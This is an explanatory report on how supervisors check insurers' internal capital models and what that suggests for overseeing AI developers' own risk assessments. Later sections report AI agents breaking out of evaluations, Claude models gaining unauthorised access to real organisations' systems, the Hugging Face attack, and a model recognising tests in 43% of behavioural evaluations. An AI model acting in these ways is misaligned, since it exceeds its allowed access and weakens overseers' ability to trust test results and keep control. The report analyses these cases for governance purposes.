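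A single correlation can also miss how risks combine in a disaster. Suppose a storm causes £100 million of claims, of which a reinsurer (a company that insures insurers) should pay £70 million. The storm alone costs the insurer £30 million, and the reinsurer's failure in a quiet year costs the insurer very little. If both happen together, the insurer loses £100 million. A model that calculates each risk separately misses the extra loss unless the insurer raises the correlation or adds a separate adjustment.

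Many insurers use copulas, functions that describe how risks move together separately from how large each risk is. Under the common Gaussian copula, joint disasters become very rare as losses get more extreme. A Student copula can make them much more frequent, so two insurers can assume the same correlation in ordinary years but very different chances of a joint disaster.

### The six approval tests

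A supervisor can test a trading model against results every day, but an insurer's total solvency capital requirement (SCR) only once a year. If the SCR correctly covers a one-in-200-year loss, the insurer has a 90% chance of going 20 years without a loss above it. If the SCR covers only a one-in-100-year loss, the chance is still 82%. Supervisors therefore have to judge how the insurer calculated the SCR, and Solvency II sets six tests for this.

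The first is the use test, which resembles the one for banks. Managers must also understand the model's limits. Rule thought misuse might be a particular danger with vendor models, since managers may trust one simply because many other insurers use it.

The statistical quality test covers data, methods and assumptions. Solvency II doesn't prescribe a method for estimating losses, but an insurer may count diversification only if its supervisor accepts how the insurer measures it. The insurer must identify what makes its risks move together, allow for diversification disappearing in extreme conditions and justify its assumptions with evidence. The evidence requirement is hard to meet for disasters that happen together, and EIOPA acknowledges that insurers often lack the data and rely on expert judgement.

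An insurer may also assume that its managers would act to limit a loss, for instance by cutting discretionary bonuses to policyholders. The action must be realistic in a crisis. When the PRA reviewed these assumptions, it found that some insurers were inconsistent and not rigorous enough.

Under the calibration test, an insurer may use a different time period or risk measure, but the result must protect policyholders as well as the one-in-200 standard does. A supervisor can ask the insurer to run its model on a benchmark portfolio to check this.

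The fourth test, profit-and-loss attribution, has no numerical pass mark, unlike the statistical test for trading desks. At least once a year, the insurer explains what caused its profits and losses and whether its model includes those causes. If it lost £30 million and the risks in the model explain only £18 million, the other £12 million may come from a risk missing from the model.

Validators independent of the model's development compare its results with actual experience and test how sensitive those results are to its assumptions. A 2018 PRA survey of life insurers' proxy models, which approximate a more detailed valuation, found that standards varied. The best insurers deliberately tested the proxy in scenarios where it was likely to be wrong. A poor proxy can produce the wrong solvency capital requirement (SCR) even when the detailed valuation is sound.

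Finally, the documentation must explain the model's design and assumptions and the circumstances in which it doesn't work well.

### Remedies, and the British changes

Under the original regulations, a supervisor could do little more than approve or reject a model. Rule noted that after approval an insurance supervisor had less scope to require extra capital than a bank supervisor has, and that any add-on had to be temporary.

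Britain changed its rules for approving insurers' models from 31 December 2024. The PRA's *PS2/24* (2024) reduced the number of detailed requirements and introduced two safeguards that let the PRA approve a model with a minor defect. The PRA can restrict how the insurer uses the model or impose a capital add-on for the defect.

The PRA's policy on add-ons, *Solvency II* (2024), sets out how to calculate them. The PRA estimates what the SCR would be if the model reflected the insurer's actual risks, then subtracts the model's SCR. If a model gives £100 million and a corrected version would give £107 million, the add-on is £7 million. The PRA expects add-ons for minor defects to total less than 10% of an insurer's SCR. Larger errors in an approved model lead to a stricter presumption.

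| Error as a share of the SCR | How the PRA treats it |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | May be significant, depending on the circumstances |
| 10% to 15% | Significant unless there is strong evidence otherwise |
| 15% or more | Significant |

When a model has a significant error, the PRA first gives the insurer time to fix it, normally no more than six months, and considers an add-on if the fix fails. It generally won't offset the error against other parts of the model that overstate risk. It can set the add-on as a percentage of the SCR, so it grows with the business.

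Insurers don't have to disclose the add-ons for minor defects. The PRA proposed requiring disclosure but dropped the idea, arguing that these defects are too small to matter much to outsiders. That is reasonable for one small add-on, but an investor comparing two insurers can't tell whose model has known defects.

The PRA can also revoke an insurer's permission to use its own model, and the insurer must then use the standard formula. To keep this option practical, the PRA expects every insurer with a model to remain able to calculate the standard formula.

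The EU's revised Solvency II directive applies from 30 January 2027. It keeps the one-in-200 target and the choice between the standard formula and an insurer's own model. Under related changes, the standard formula accounts for the possibility that negative interest rates fall further, which the old formula ruled out. The PRA had already asked British life insurers to include negative rates in their models.

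### How much insurers' models differ

EIOPA regularly has insurers run their models on the same portfolios. Its *YE2022 Comparative Study on Market and Credit Risk Modelling* (2024) includes portfolios of assets alone, liabilities alone and the two together. The combined portfolios matter because a fall in interest rates raises the value of an insurer's bonds but also the value of what it owes policyholders.

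The latest study (EIOPA, 2026) uses data from the end of 2024. Its 22 participants, from seven countries, hold nearly all the euro investments of insurers with approved models for these risks. EIOPA found "moderate to significant dispersion" in some results and attributed part of it to features of the models and businesses that supervisors already know about.

*EIOPA's Year-End 2024 Study on Market and Credit Risk Confirms the Need* (Esposito, 2026), a consultant's summary, reports that insurers' models agreed fairly well on major share indices, which have long price histories. They differed more on property, lower-rated corporate bonds and some governments' debt. Banks' models show a similar pattern. Almost no insurer explicitly modelled physical climate risk, so close agreement on that risk would not be evidence that the models are right.

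EIOPA's diversification study went further than any of the bank comparisons by swapping one part of the model between insurers. It collected simulated profits and losses for each risk, using end-2019 data. The second phase covered 99 individual insurers and 10 groups. The study kept one insurer's estimates of each separate risk, then used a similar insurer's assumptions about how the risks move together to recalculate the SCR.

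For life insurers and insurance groups, the choice of assumptions changed the SCR by 15% to 20% on average. An insurer with an SCR of £100 million could have needed £15 million to £20 million more capital, or that much less, under another insurer's approved assumptions. Reinsurers' SCRs varied the least.

This doesn't mean that anyone's SCR was 15% to 20% too low. The way risks depend on each other can differ between insurers, and EIOPA had to fit insurers' different risk categories into a common set. Some insurers had only one suitable peer. When national supervisors investigated the outliers, they could explain most of them by the insurer's business, its modelling choices or the study's simplifications. One supervisor's use of the analysis led to a minor model change. Where modelling choices explain an outlier, the supervisor still has to judge whether those choices are right.

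### Model drift

A model that passes every test can later weaken through a series of small changes. The PRA calls this model drift, the risk that the modelled SCR gradually stops reflecting the insurer's risks. It looks for drift by comparing the modelled SCR with simpler measures, such as the standard formula and the insurer's best estimate of what it owes policyholders.

Insurers have a motive to let drift happen, because a lower requirement raises their return on equity. Rule also worried that they might update their models where risks had fallen and neglect areas where risks had grown. Early requests fit that concern, as insurers had proposed considerably more changes that reduced capital than changes that increased it, according to Compliance Monitor's *One year into Solvency II, BoE re-thinks "intrusive approach" to model approval*.

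In 2016 and 2017, British general insurers' modelled requirements rose roughly in line with the simpler measures, but life insurers' rose much less. With another year of data, the Bank of England's *How does the Prudential Regulation Authority check that insurance firms are ensuring* (2020) found a gap for both groups, smaller for general insurers.

Suppose a life insurer's modelled solvency capital requirement rises from £70 million to £77 million while its standard formula result rises from £100 million to £120 million. The ratio of the modelled figure to the standard formula figure falls from 70% to 64%. The fall may be justified if the insurer has bought illiquid assets whose risk the standard formula overstates, but it may be model drift if the insurer has only assumed that credit spreads will widen less in a crisis.

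The Bank attributed most of the gap to real changes, including more reinsurance, transfers of business around Brexit and growth in products that need little capital. But it also found that the typical life insurer had significantly reduced its estimate of credit-spread risk for unclear reasons. Some general insurers seemed to have weakened their assumptions about insurance losses, and the PRA raised this with each of them. The evidence supports some drift in particular assumptions, but not a general collapse in standards. It covers only three years, all before the pandemic.

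The insurers' trade association objected to the monitoring itself. According to Insurance Insider's *ABI outlines concerns around PRA ‘model drift’ plans*, it thought the plans called into question the reason for having internal models. An insurer builds a model because the standard formula doesn't fit its business, so a difference between the two isn't evidence of a fault, but a growing difference is a good reason to ask questions.

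The PRA has partly accepted this. Under its *Solvency II* statement on drift, it has expected yearly standard formula results only for non-life business since September 2025, because it finds the comparison most useful there. It relies more on other measures for life insurers. The formula may well be a poor benchmark for life insurers, but their modelled requirements had also fallen furthest relative to it.

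### Why there is no output floor

Rule's comparison of the two industries helps explain why insurers have no equivalent of the banking output floor. Regulators designed the standardised approach for banks to require more capital than a typical bank's own models would. In insurance, they designed both the standard formula and the models to cover the same one-in-200 loss. The formula estimates this for an average insurer, and an unusual insurer may properly need much less or much more capital than the formula requires.

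A floor could therefore penalise the wrong insurer. Suppose two insurers each have a standard formula result of £100 million. The first has bought reinsurance that the formula doesn't fully recognise, and its model correctly gives £65 million. The second needs £100 million, but its model gives only £75 million. A floor of 72.5% would raise the first insurer's requirement by £7.5 million and leave the second's unchanged. EIOPA, like the Basel Committee, also sees some value in firms using different models.

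The case for a floor is that insurers control much of the calculation. A bank can't use its model to lower its capital requirement by assuming that credit losses and trading losses will offset each other. An insurer can make this kind of assumption, and almost no data exist to test it. Insurers also have no binding leverage ratio. Solvency II sets a lower Minimum Capital Requirement using a simple formula based mainly on premiums and liabilities, but the result must normally fall between 25% and 45% of the Solvency Capital Requirement (SCR). A model that makes the SCR too low can therefore lower the minimum too.

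A floor would limit the damage from a very bad model, but the evidence so far doesn't show that supervisors have approved many such models. The 15% to 20% differences in EIOPA's study would often be too small to trigger a 72.5% floor. Britain's add-ons are better suited to errors of that size, if the PRA can find them.

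## How governments use AI developers' own risk assessments

A bank or insurer needs its supervisor's permission before it relies on its own model, but an AI developer generally doesn't need permission to rely on its own risk assessment. The developer sets the danger thresholds, designs the tests, interprets the results and decides whether to release the product. Governments mostly learn the outcome from documents the developer publishes or sends them.

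### What a self-assessment contains

A developer's self-assessment starts from capability thresholds, which describe abilities that would make a model much more dangerous. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has two for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one, CB-1, concerns known weapons. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, a model reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the extremely specialised expertise that a well-resourced team needs to design and deploy a new weapon. Reaching a threshold commits the developer to stronger safeguards but doesn't rule out a release.

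The developer publishes its test results in a system card, a document that accompanies each major release. It also has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains such an argument about misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. The argument rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has failed to notice is "very unlikely".

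A supervisor can compare a 0.5% probability of default with the defaults that follow, but can't easily check a risk described as "very unlikely" in the same way. Anthropic lists ways its argument could fail, for instance if models recognise tests more often than it believes. It also had Claude review the assessment, but Claude is its own model, so the review is hardly independent.

Anthropic had changed its thresholds for novel weapons and for the automation of AI research since its previous report. The new versions may well be better. But unlike a bank, which can't revise the 99.9% confidence level in the capital formula, a developer can redefine the level of danger at which its own commitments begin.

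### The judgement on Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released one new model in two versions on 9 November 2026, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable 5.2 has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to all users. Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards, and organisations have to apply for it. Before the release, Anthropic had to decide whether the model had reached CB-2.

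Part of the evidence came from an exercise in which people used Mythos 5.2 on two research tasks, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Graders then scored their reports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main results from the system card:

- In the bacteriophage task, 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. In the rare-earth task, 14 of 16 thought so.
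- Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, an earlier model. At eight hours a day, that is 120 hours of work.
- No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- The model cited literature of only superficial relevance and overestimated how new its ideas were.

Anthropic concluded that the model was below CB-2. In September it had reached the same conclusion about the previous version, with some uncertainty, in its *System Card* (2026). According to InstantWiki's *The Claude Fable*, an unofficial summary of the documents for an earlier release, the company's experts report their findings to an Anthropic executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes the final decision.

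The conclusion makes sense if feasibility matters most, since writing an unworkable plan faster doesn't make it more dangerous. Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews most system cards, agreed with the conclusion but wanted to know what higher number would have triggered the threshold. A bank, by contrast, knows before the year starts that ten backtesting exceptions will put its trading model in the red zone. Mowshowitz also doubted that this kind of exercise would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

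METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times, and perhaps as much as three times. Mowshowitz thought that was enough to cross the threshold for automated AI research, and Anthropic thought it wasn't. A bank and its supervisor can have the same kind of argument, but the supervisor can end it with a binding decision.

Other outsiders also had to rely on what Anthropic published. When MCNAIR reviewed the CB-2 finding for Mythos 5.1, it noted that Anthropic depended on tests that need a lot of human labour. The newest automated test for CB-2 that MCNAIR knew of dated from May. Trials with human experts are probably more realistic, but an outsider can't easily repeat them.

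The published figures can also omit information that readers need. Anthropic found that in 43% of one set of behavioural tests, Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and this affected a real choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The LessWrong user cheema (2026) writes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the system card gives little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour. The results make it harder to tell how far good behaviour in a test predicts good behaviour in use, though they don't bear directly on the biology finding because the tests concern misalignment.

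### What the laws require

Three laws now deal directly with self-assessments of the most capable models. None requires an authority to approve the result before release.

| Law | Who chooses the method | Approval before release | What can follow from a wrong assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The developer, within broad requirements | No | An order to restrict or withdraw the model; a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
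| California's SB 53 | The developer | No | Up to $1 million per violation, but not for an honest and reasonable mistake about the risk |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer | No | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, for missing reports or false statements |

The EU law covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must notify the European Commission of the model, test it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives the details, and a developer that doesn't sign it must show in some other way that it complies with the law. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

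Under the safety chapter, the developer defines its own risk tiers and may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable. It sends the Commission's AI Office a report on the model, normally by the day of release. In the report, it must justify its decision and describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. This partly answers Mowshowitz's question about the missing number, though the public may not see the answer. The developer must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless it can't find any or the model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

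The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine a developer only if the developer was at least negligent.

California's law, in force since January 2026, relies on public disclosure. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework that sets out its thresholds and safeguards. With each new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessment and of any role outside evaluators played. It must also send the state's emergency office regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. If it materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and the reasons for the change.

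The law defines a catastrophic risk as one where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that New York's definition also depends on a single incident. Small harms that add up to a large one therefore don't count.

New York's act takes effect in January 2027 and, after amendments, closely resembles California's. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises the state's banks, will receive the reports. The amendments removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under that ban, which was in the version legislators passed in June 2025, a court could have decided that a developer had judged the risk wrongly.

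This emphasis on disclosure was partly a reaction to the fight over SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Carnegie Endowment (2025) described how state legislators then shifted from liability towards transparency.

Suppose Mythos 5.2 turned out to be above CB-2, and Anthropic had honestly and reasonably concluded that it wasn't. In California, Anthropic would owe nothing for publishing the wrong conclusion. The European Commission could order Anthropic to restrict the model, but only after its release. For a company with €10 billion of turnover, the maximum EU fine is 3%, or €300 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

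### Outside testers and the limits on their access

Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models for their governments. Neither has a general legal right to demand access to a model, so they depend largely on agreements with developers. The British institute and METR both tested Mythos 5.2, and their findings appear in Anthropic's system card, but neither could have stopped the release.

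Developers may also pay for the testing. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reported that METR's inquiry into a hack of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, used $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI had paid for. An evaluator that relies on a company's credits can't easily keep investigating after the company wants it to stop, though this doesn't show that METR was lenient. The consultants in the ECB's review of banks' models, by contrast, worked under banking supervisors.

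Audits are about to become more common. On 29 September six companies signed an accord with President Trump that promised independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described the accord as a self-regulatory framework. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the companies have since agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, with January dates for control standards and board reviews. The accord is not legally binding, so a company would not break the law by missing the deadline.

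In a September letter, ARI (2026) and other campaign groups asked Senate leaders to go further and require independent audits against standards set by the government. California's legislature has passed a bill, SB 813, under which the state would certify independent verifiers by 2028.

A legal right of access would not help much without enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a requirement to pass a test before release would be effective only to the extent that CAISI had the people and tools to keep up. It adds that, with roughly five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private assessment industry.

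Keeping up with new releases may be the harder problem for regulators. Anthropic published the system card for Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and released Mythos 5.2 ten weeks later. The ECB's model investigations took 30 weeks on average. An inspection of Mythos 5.1 that took that long and started on 1 September would end in late March 2027, about 20 weeks after the release of Mythos 5.2.

### Three bills in Congress

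The American government has already intervened in the release of AI models, without a law written for that purpose. It issued an export-control directive on 12 June 2026, and Anthropic then suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic has since released newer versions of both.

Three bills would give such powers a clearer legal basis. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). They differ in how much of the developer's judgement they would replace.

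| Bill | Who tests the model | Who decides whether it is safe enough |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | The developer, unless the government blocks the model |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The government, before release |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators inside the company | The government, which sets the standards and can block release |

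The FRONTIER Act would replace the least of the developer's own judgment, because it contains no binding federal safety standards. The developer would still choose what to measure and how much risk to accept, and outsiders would check its work.

The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require developers to get a licence for each advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The government would make the final judgement, but would base it on evidence from private testers.

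The SAFE AI draft would go furthest. Government evaluators would test a model even before the company used it internally, because a developer may use a powerful model for months before selling it. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models gain new capabilities, or require a stated level of human oversight. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties, so an overly optimistic assessment could cost them money even if the government had also missed the error.

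The draft's main weakness is that, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. If Anthropic kept releasing a new version every ten weeks, it would release seven more in that time. Only the SAFE AI draft has a Republican sponsor, and none of the three bills is law.

### Notification, approval and neither

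California's and New York's laws resemble the notifications that banks send about minor model changes. The firm tells the authority what it has decided but doesn't need its approval. The EU's system is closer to the ECB's new, faster procedure for credit models, in which any investigation may come after the launch. The ECB's temporary floor limits what the bank can gain in the meantime, whereas a developer in the EU can sell its model without any such limit until the Commission intervenes. The FRONTIER Act would also create a notification system, with compulsory outside checks and a power to stop the model.

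Under the MONITOR Act, the government would approve the product itself, as medicines regulators do. A bank supervisor instead approves the method for measuring risk and leaves the bank to decide whom to lend to. The SAFE AI draft also includes government testing. The nearest banking equivalent is the Federal Reserve's stress test, in which the authority also produces its own estimate.

The White House accord has no counterpart in bank capital rules, because banks can't opt out of capital requirements. The rules also contain nothing like the SAFE AI draft's limits on the growth of capabilities. The closest case in banking is the Federal Reserve's cap on Wells Fargo's total assets from 2018 to 2025, but that was a penalty for one bank's misconduct.

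## Which banking checks could be applied to AI developers

Some AI developers now cite bank supervision as a model. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that independent evaluators work permanently inside AI companies, as bank supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Julie Andersen Hill, a banking expert and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, saw a fundamental difference, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese report of a CNBC article. Bank examiners can order a bank to stop a line of business or replace its managers, while Amodei's evaluators could only investigate and report. Hill said that if the company also chose the evaluators and could ignore them, they would look much like an internal compliance department.

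Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism in *Who Can Say No?*. A bank can't stop paying a supervisor it disagrees with. The bank and its supervisor also know in advance how measures escalate, from a question to a warning to an order, and finally to an action such as freezing a product or blocking a dividend. Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to pay evaluators through a common fund and to sign contracts that let an outsider halt certain steps, such as a very large training run. As a start, they ask only that information be published, including who holds which powers.

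*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) follows the Basel rules most closely. It translates six Basel III mechanisms into controls on the AI systems that developers use internally, so that riskier systems need more testing and tighter restrictions, much as riskier loans need more capital. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites banking, nuclear power and meat production among the industries with on-site inspection.

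Mehta's six mechanisms don't include backtesting or comparing different models on the same portfolio, and Rosenbacke and colleagues write more about powers than measurement. Any account of how the checks on bank models would work for AI is therefore largely inferred from the banking record.

| Check | What it needs | AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Backtesting | A numerical forecast and frequent outcomes | Possible for minor incidents, not for catastrophes |
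| Shared-portfolio comparison | Several assessors answering one question about one model | Possible, but not yet a regular exercise |
| On-site review | Skilled staff, access and the power to order repairs | Access has begun, without the power |
| Input floor | A parameter on an agreed scale | Proposals only |
| Output floor | A simple rule that works without the developer's judgement | A simple trigger in EU law, but the safeguards still depend mainly on the developer's assessment |

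### Backtesting against incidents

A developer could backtest its forecasts of frequent events, such as how many times its agents will try to get around a restriction in the next quarter.

Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a search that could serve as such a test. After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of an evaluation, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 of its own evaluation transcripts. It found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. If Anthropic had forecast one such incident per 100,000 transcripts, it would have expected about 1.4 incidents. Even if that forecast were correct, about 5% of such searches would find four or more, assuming incidents are independent, so the result would cast doubt on the forecast but not disprove it.

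The number of exceptions also depends on how carefully the AI developer looks for them, whereas a trading loss appears in a bank's accounts whether or not anyone looks for it. At OpenAI, engineers noticed some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A developer that searches carelessly would record fewer exceptions and get a better score, so an outsider would have to check the search as well as the count.

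### Giving several assessors the same model

A shared test should be easier to arrange for AI than for mortgages. Two banks rarely lend to the same homeowner, but a developer can give any number of assessors the same access to a model, and anyone can download a model whose weights (the numbers that training produces) are public. The references in Charnock and colleagues show that METR and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, both tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. Their results would be comparable only if both organisations had answered the same question on the same scale.

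*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common template for developers' reports because the law leaves developers wide discretion over the contents. A template would help readers find the same topics in each report. But each developer would still be describing its own model, so a reader couldn't tell whether a model was safer or had been assessed more leniently. Bank supervisors had the same difficulty when comparing banks' average risk weights.

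A shared test could also look for bias, as the German study did by comparing two banks' PDs for the same company. A supervisor could check whether a developer's results for its own models are consistently more favourable than an outsider's results for the same models. With only about five frontier developers, collecting enough cases would take years.

### Inspectors without a supervisor's powers

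Of these checks, on-site review has advanced the most in 2026. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

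These reviews were very small by banking standards. The METR employee's visit took three person-weeks, while the on-site part of an average ECB model investigation took about 120.

Independent evaluators' access has since improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was getting employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the terms fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

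Placing evaluators inside a developer matters because some risks arise long before a model is ready for release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it hopes to become an embedded evaluator, but the dates of the incident support it.

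Evidence from banking suggests that inspections are useful partly because they produce information. The conference slides *Supervision Matters* (Columbia SIPA/Bank Policy Institute, 2026) summarise research in which examiners added knowledge that public data lacked, and examinations made banks recognise losses sooner. Banks probably did so partly because examiners have the power to give orders. An evaluator at an AI company can publish a defect and take it to the board, but then has to wait for the company to act.

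Supervisory powers also don't help if nobody uses them. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that Switzerland's supervisor, FINMA, had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest ones before the bank collapsed in 2023. The failures of three large American banks that spring led Tarullo to ask *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (2026). *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), a study of how American supervisors examine lenders for discrimination, warns that the way supervisors use their discretion can also change when the government does.

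### Floors for AI

An input floor needs a number to hold up. Mehta proposes one called effective compute-at-risk, a rough measure of how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

ECAR = C × A × R

The score is C × A × R, where C is the computing power used in training, A is the model's autonomy and R is its reach, meaning the share of users and systems it could affect. A and R run from 0 to 1. With C at 100 and A at 0.8, a model in wide use (R = 1) scores 80. If the developer keeps the model in a closed test environment and sets R at 0.001, the score is 0.08. Mehta would therefore set a small minimum for R for the most capable models. A minimum of 0.05 (an invented figure) would raise the score to 4.

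The Hugging Face attack is a good argument for such a floor. The agents were in a restricted test environment, so their developer could have put their reach close to zero, but they got out. Like the 0.05% minimum for PDs, though, the floor would correct only extremely low values. A developer that sets R at 0.3 when it should be 0.6 would halve its score, and the floor would not correct the error. A PD can eventually be checked against actual defaults, but there is no comparable check yet for R.

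*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) borrows more directly from banking, modelling its measure of a single agent's risk on probability of default (PD), loss given default (LGD) and exposure at default (EAD). This could work where agents make many small decisions whose errors have a monetary cost, such as approving refunds. "Exposure" is much harder to define when an agent helps someone with a biological weapon.

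Mehta also proposes an output floor. Official tables would list the values of A and R for any trained evaluator to use, and developers would publish the official score next to their own. These tables don't exist yet. A cruder version would require fixed safeguards for every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute. The EU already has a compute threshold, but crossing it mainly triggers an assessment by the developer and doesn't require fixed safeguards.

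### Three developers, one model

An invented example shows how a comparison and a floor would work together. A supervisor gives three developers the same model and asks each to measure how often it can break into simulated company networks. All three have promised strong safeguards for any model that breaks into at least 20% of the networks.

| Developer | Attempts allowed per network | Networks breached | Equivalent with ten attempts |
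|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4% | 34% |
| B | 3 | 12% | 35% |
| C | 10 | 33% | 33% |

Only C's method would trigger the safeguards. The last column assumes that every attempt has the same independent chance of success, so a model with a 4% chance in one attempt has a 1 − 0.96^10, or 34%, chance of succeeding at least once in ten. Nearly all the difference between the results comes from the number of attempts. Real attackers can try again, so the supervisor orders A and B to allow ten attempts. Until A has changed its tests, the supervisor treats a single-attempt success rate of 2.2% or more as enough to trigger the safeguards, because 2.2% in one attempt is equivalent to 20% in ten.

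The supervisor then asks all three to test A's next product. They now use the same method and report success rates of 8% to 10%, well below the line. But all three gave the model the same basic hacking tools, and criminals with better tools would succeed on 40% of networks. Because the three results agree, the supervisor finds nothing to investigate, as with five banks that had all left out the recession.

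A floor would still apply despite the shared error. Suppose a rule requires any model trained with more than 10^26 calculations to have monitoring for misuse, protection against theft and identity checks for users who want it for security work, whatever the assessments conclude. A's model was trained with 3 × 10^26, so it would get these safeguards.

Suppose the three developers release 12 models in a year and the safeguards cost $20 million for each model that needs them.

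| Models | Number | Flagged by the developers | Covered by the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large and dangerous | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Large and harmless | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Small and dangerous | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Small and harmless | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The assessments and the floor each catch two of the three dangerous models, and together they catch all three. Adding the floor to the assessments extends the safeguards to five more models and costs $100 million, of which $80 million is spent on harmless ones. If an attack using the model that the assessments miss would do $1 billion of damage, the floor must cut the probability of that attack by at least ten percentage points to be worth its cost, and nobody knows whether it would.

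Developers would also adapt to a fixed threshold. A developer could train its next model with slightly less than 10^26 calculations and improve it in ways that need little compute, just as banks under Basel I could make riskier loans within the same risk weight. Mehta prefers thresholds that move with the industry because they are harder to plan around, but moving thresholds also make it harder for a small company to know what it will have to pay for. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Anthropic's call for mandatory testing would bring accusations that the company wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance.

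### Where the comparison fails

Banks measure every risk in money. AI developers may rate a risk with a score such as "moderate" or "critical", or place it in a table cell that combines "unlikely" with "high" impact, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). Oxford AIGI's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) adds that developers' frameworks often leave out how a test result translates into likelihood and severity. If one developer calls a risk "moderate" and another calls it "low", a supervisor can't tell whether they disagree.

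The lack of a common unit for AI risks also affects the remedy. An extra £10 million of capital absorbs losses from fraud as well as from bad loans, so it protects the bank against other risks even if the supervisor has misjudged one. A filter for dangerous biology questions, however, does not stop an agent from hacking its way out of a test. Mehta points out that AI also has no lender of last resort. A central bank can lend to a failing bank, but no institution can do the equivalent once a misaligned system has spread.

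The lack of loss history is even more serious. If each release had a 9.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, there would still be a 1 in 20 chance that 30 comparable models caused none. Ruling out a 1 in 1,000 chance per release with the same confidence would take about 3,000 releases without a catastrophe. A record of 30 releases would also be weaker evidence than this calculation assumes, because each new model differs from the ones before it.

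Bank rules also assume that a validated model will behave consistently from one review to the next. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) finds this assumption in the American guidance on model risk. Juneja and Sane (2026), in *Supervising what you cannot inspect*, contrast a bank's traditional credit scorecard, a short and fixed list of factors, with AI models that change continuously. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers publish how long each generation took to build and how long outsiders took to check it, and commit in advance to what the checkers must finish before the next step. They accept that developers would try to game both numbers.

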